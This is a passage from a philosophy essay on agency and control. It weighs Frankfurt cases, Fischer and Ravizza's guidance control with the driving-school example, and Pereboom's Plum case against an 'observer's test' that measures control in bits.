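An observer who also sees whether Black intervenes can infer Jones's inclination completely. If Jones was equally likely to be inclined either way, the score for this more detailed outcome is 1 bit. Some philosophers reply to Frankfurt that Jones did have an alternative, because he could have triggered the intervention. John Martin Fischer calls such slight alternatives "flickers of freedom" and doubts that they can make someone responsible. Shepherd explains that Seth Shabo similarly requires a *robust* alternative,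 one that it is up to the agent to realise. Triggering Black's device without knowing about it doesn't seem to meet this requirement.

Shepherd distinguishes two meanings of the phrase "up to an agent". On the robust reading, a result is up to someone only if an alternative is too. On the simple reading, the person only needs to be able to bring the result about reliably, without compulsion and with nothing stopping her from planning to do so. Shepherd finds the simple reading acceptable in at least some cases. He mentions Frankfurt's idea of someone whose motives are so strong, and so central to how she sees the world, that she can do only one thing, though what she does may still be up to her.

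Shepherd also discusses Wayne Wu, whose theory of agency gives alternatives a larger role. Wu argues that an agent has to select among several possible targets and responses, so a creature that could respond to each stimulus in only one way would have only reflexes and would never act. Such a creature would score zero on the observer's test from every starting state. But Wu's argument concerns what a creature has to be able to do in general to count as an agent, so it doesn't follow that Jones was not acting on the day Black was watching.

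Barry (2009), in *Intentional Action, Deviance, and Causation*, leaves open whether acting intentionally and acting freely require the same kind of control. He points out that even philosophers who think determinism would rule out free action don't claim it would rule out intentional action. Alternatives may therefore matter for freedom without being necessary for intentional action. Barry also argues that making a difference is not enough for control, because an agent's nerves or resentment can determine what happens while she loses control of what she is doing.

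### Guidance control

Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in *Responsibility and Control* (1998), distinguish two kinds of control that usually go together. An agent with *regulative control* can bring about either a result or an alternative to it. An agent with *guidance control* brings about the actual result in the right way, whether or not an alternative was possible.

Their example is a learner called Sally in a driving-school car with dual controls. She steers to the right. Her instructor is happy with this, but if she had shown any sign of going another way, he would have used his own controls to make the car go right. Sally guides the car to the right but can't make it go anywhere else, so she has guidance control over its movement without regulative control.

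According to Fischer and Ravizza, guidance control requires that the process leading to the action be the agent's own and moderately responsive to reasons. The agent must be able to recognise a sensible range of reasons, and in at least one possible situation the same process must lead her to act otherwise for a good enough reason. When we imagine these other situations, we hold fixed the process that actually operated. We ignore what the instructor would have done, because his intervention would be a different process.

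This brings back part of the observer's test, applied to the process instead of the outcome. If we disconnect the instructor's controls, the car's direction shows which way Sally chose to steer, and she scores 1 bit if she chooses left and right equally often. With the instructor ready to intervene, she scores zero, although she does exactly the same things when she steers right. But guidance control doesn't require her to vary her choices. If she would turn left only to avoid hitting a child, and she never meets one, she always turns right and scores zero even without the instructor, although she is still responding to reasons.

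Critics have argued that responding to reasons isn't enough for freedom. Buckareff describes a case by Derk Pereboom in which neuroscientists press a button that makes a man called Plum reason more selfishly. As a result, Plum decides to commit a murder. Pereboom assumes that Plum's reasoning is still moderately responsive to reasons, but says Plum is not free or responsible. He then argues there is no relevant difference between Plum and an ordinary person in a world where earlier causes determine every decision.

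Buckareff replies that there is such a difference. In Plum's case, as in that of the neurophysiologist's patient, the causal chain passes through another person who has the power to ensure the result. On his view, Plum doesn't even make the decision intentionally, let alone freely. An ordinary causal process involves no such person, so it need not take away anyone's agency. Fischer and Ravizza can also appeal to their requirement that the process that produces the action be the agent's own. All of these replies depend on where Plum's reasoning came from, which an observer can't learn from his actions.

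A defender of the observer's test can accept all this and say that the test measures control over which outcome occurs, not over how it comes about. Sally has no control over whether the car goes right or left, so persuading her won't help a passenger who needs to go left. For that passenger, a score of zero is correct. But suppose the car goes right and hits a gatepost, and the owner wants to know who was driving. The score is zero whether Sally or the instructor turned the wheel, so the owner has to find out some other way.
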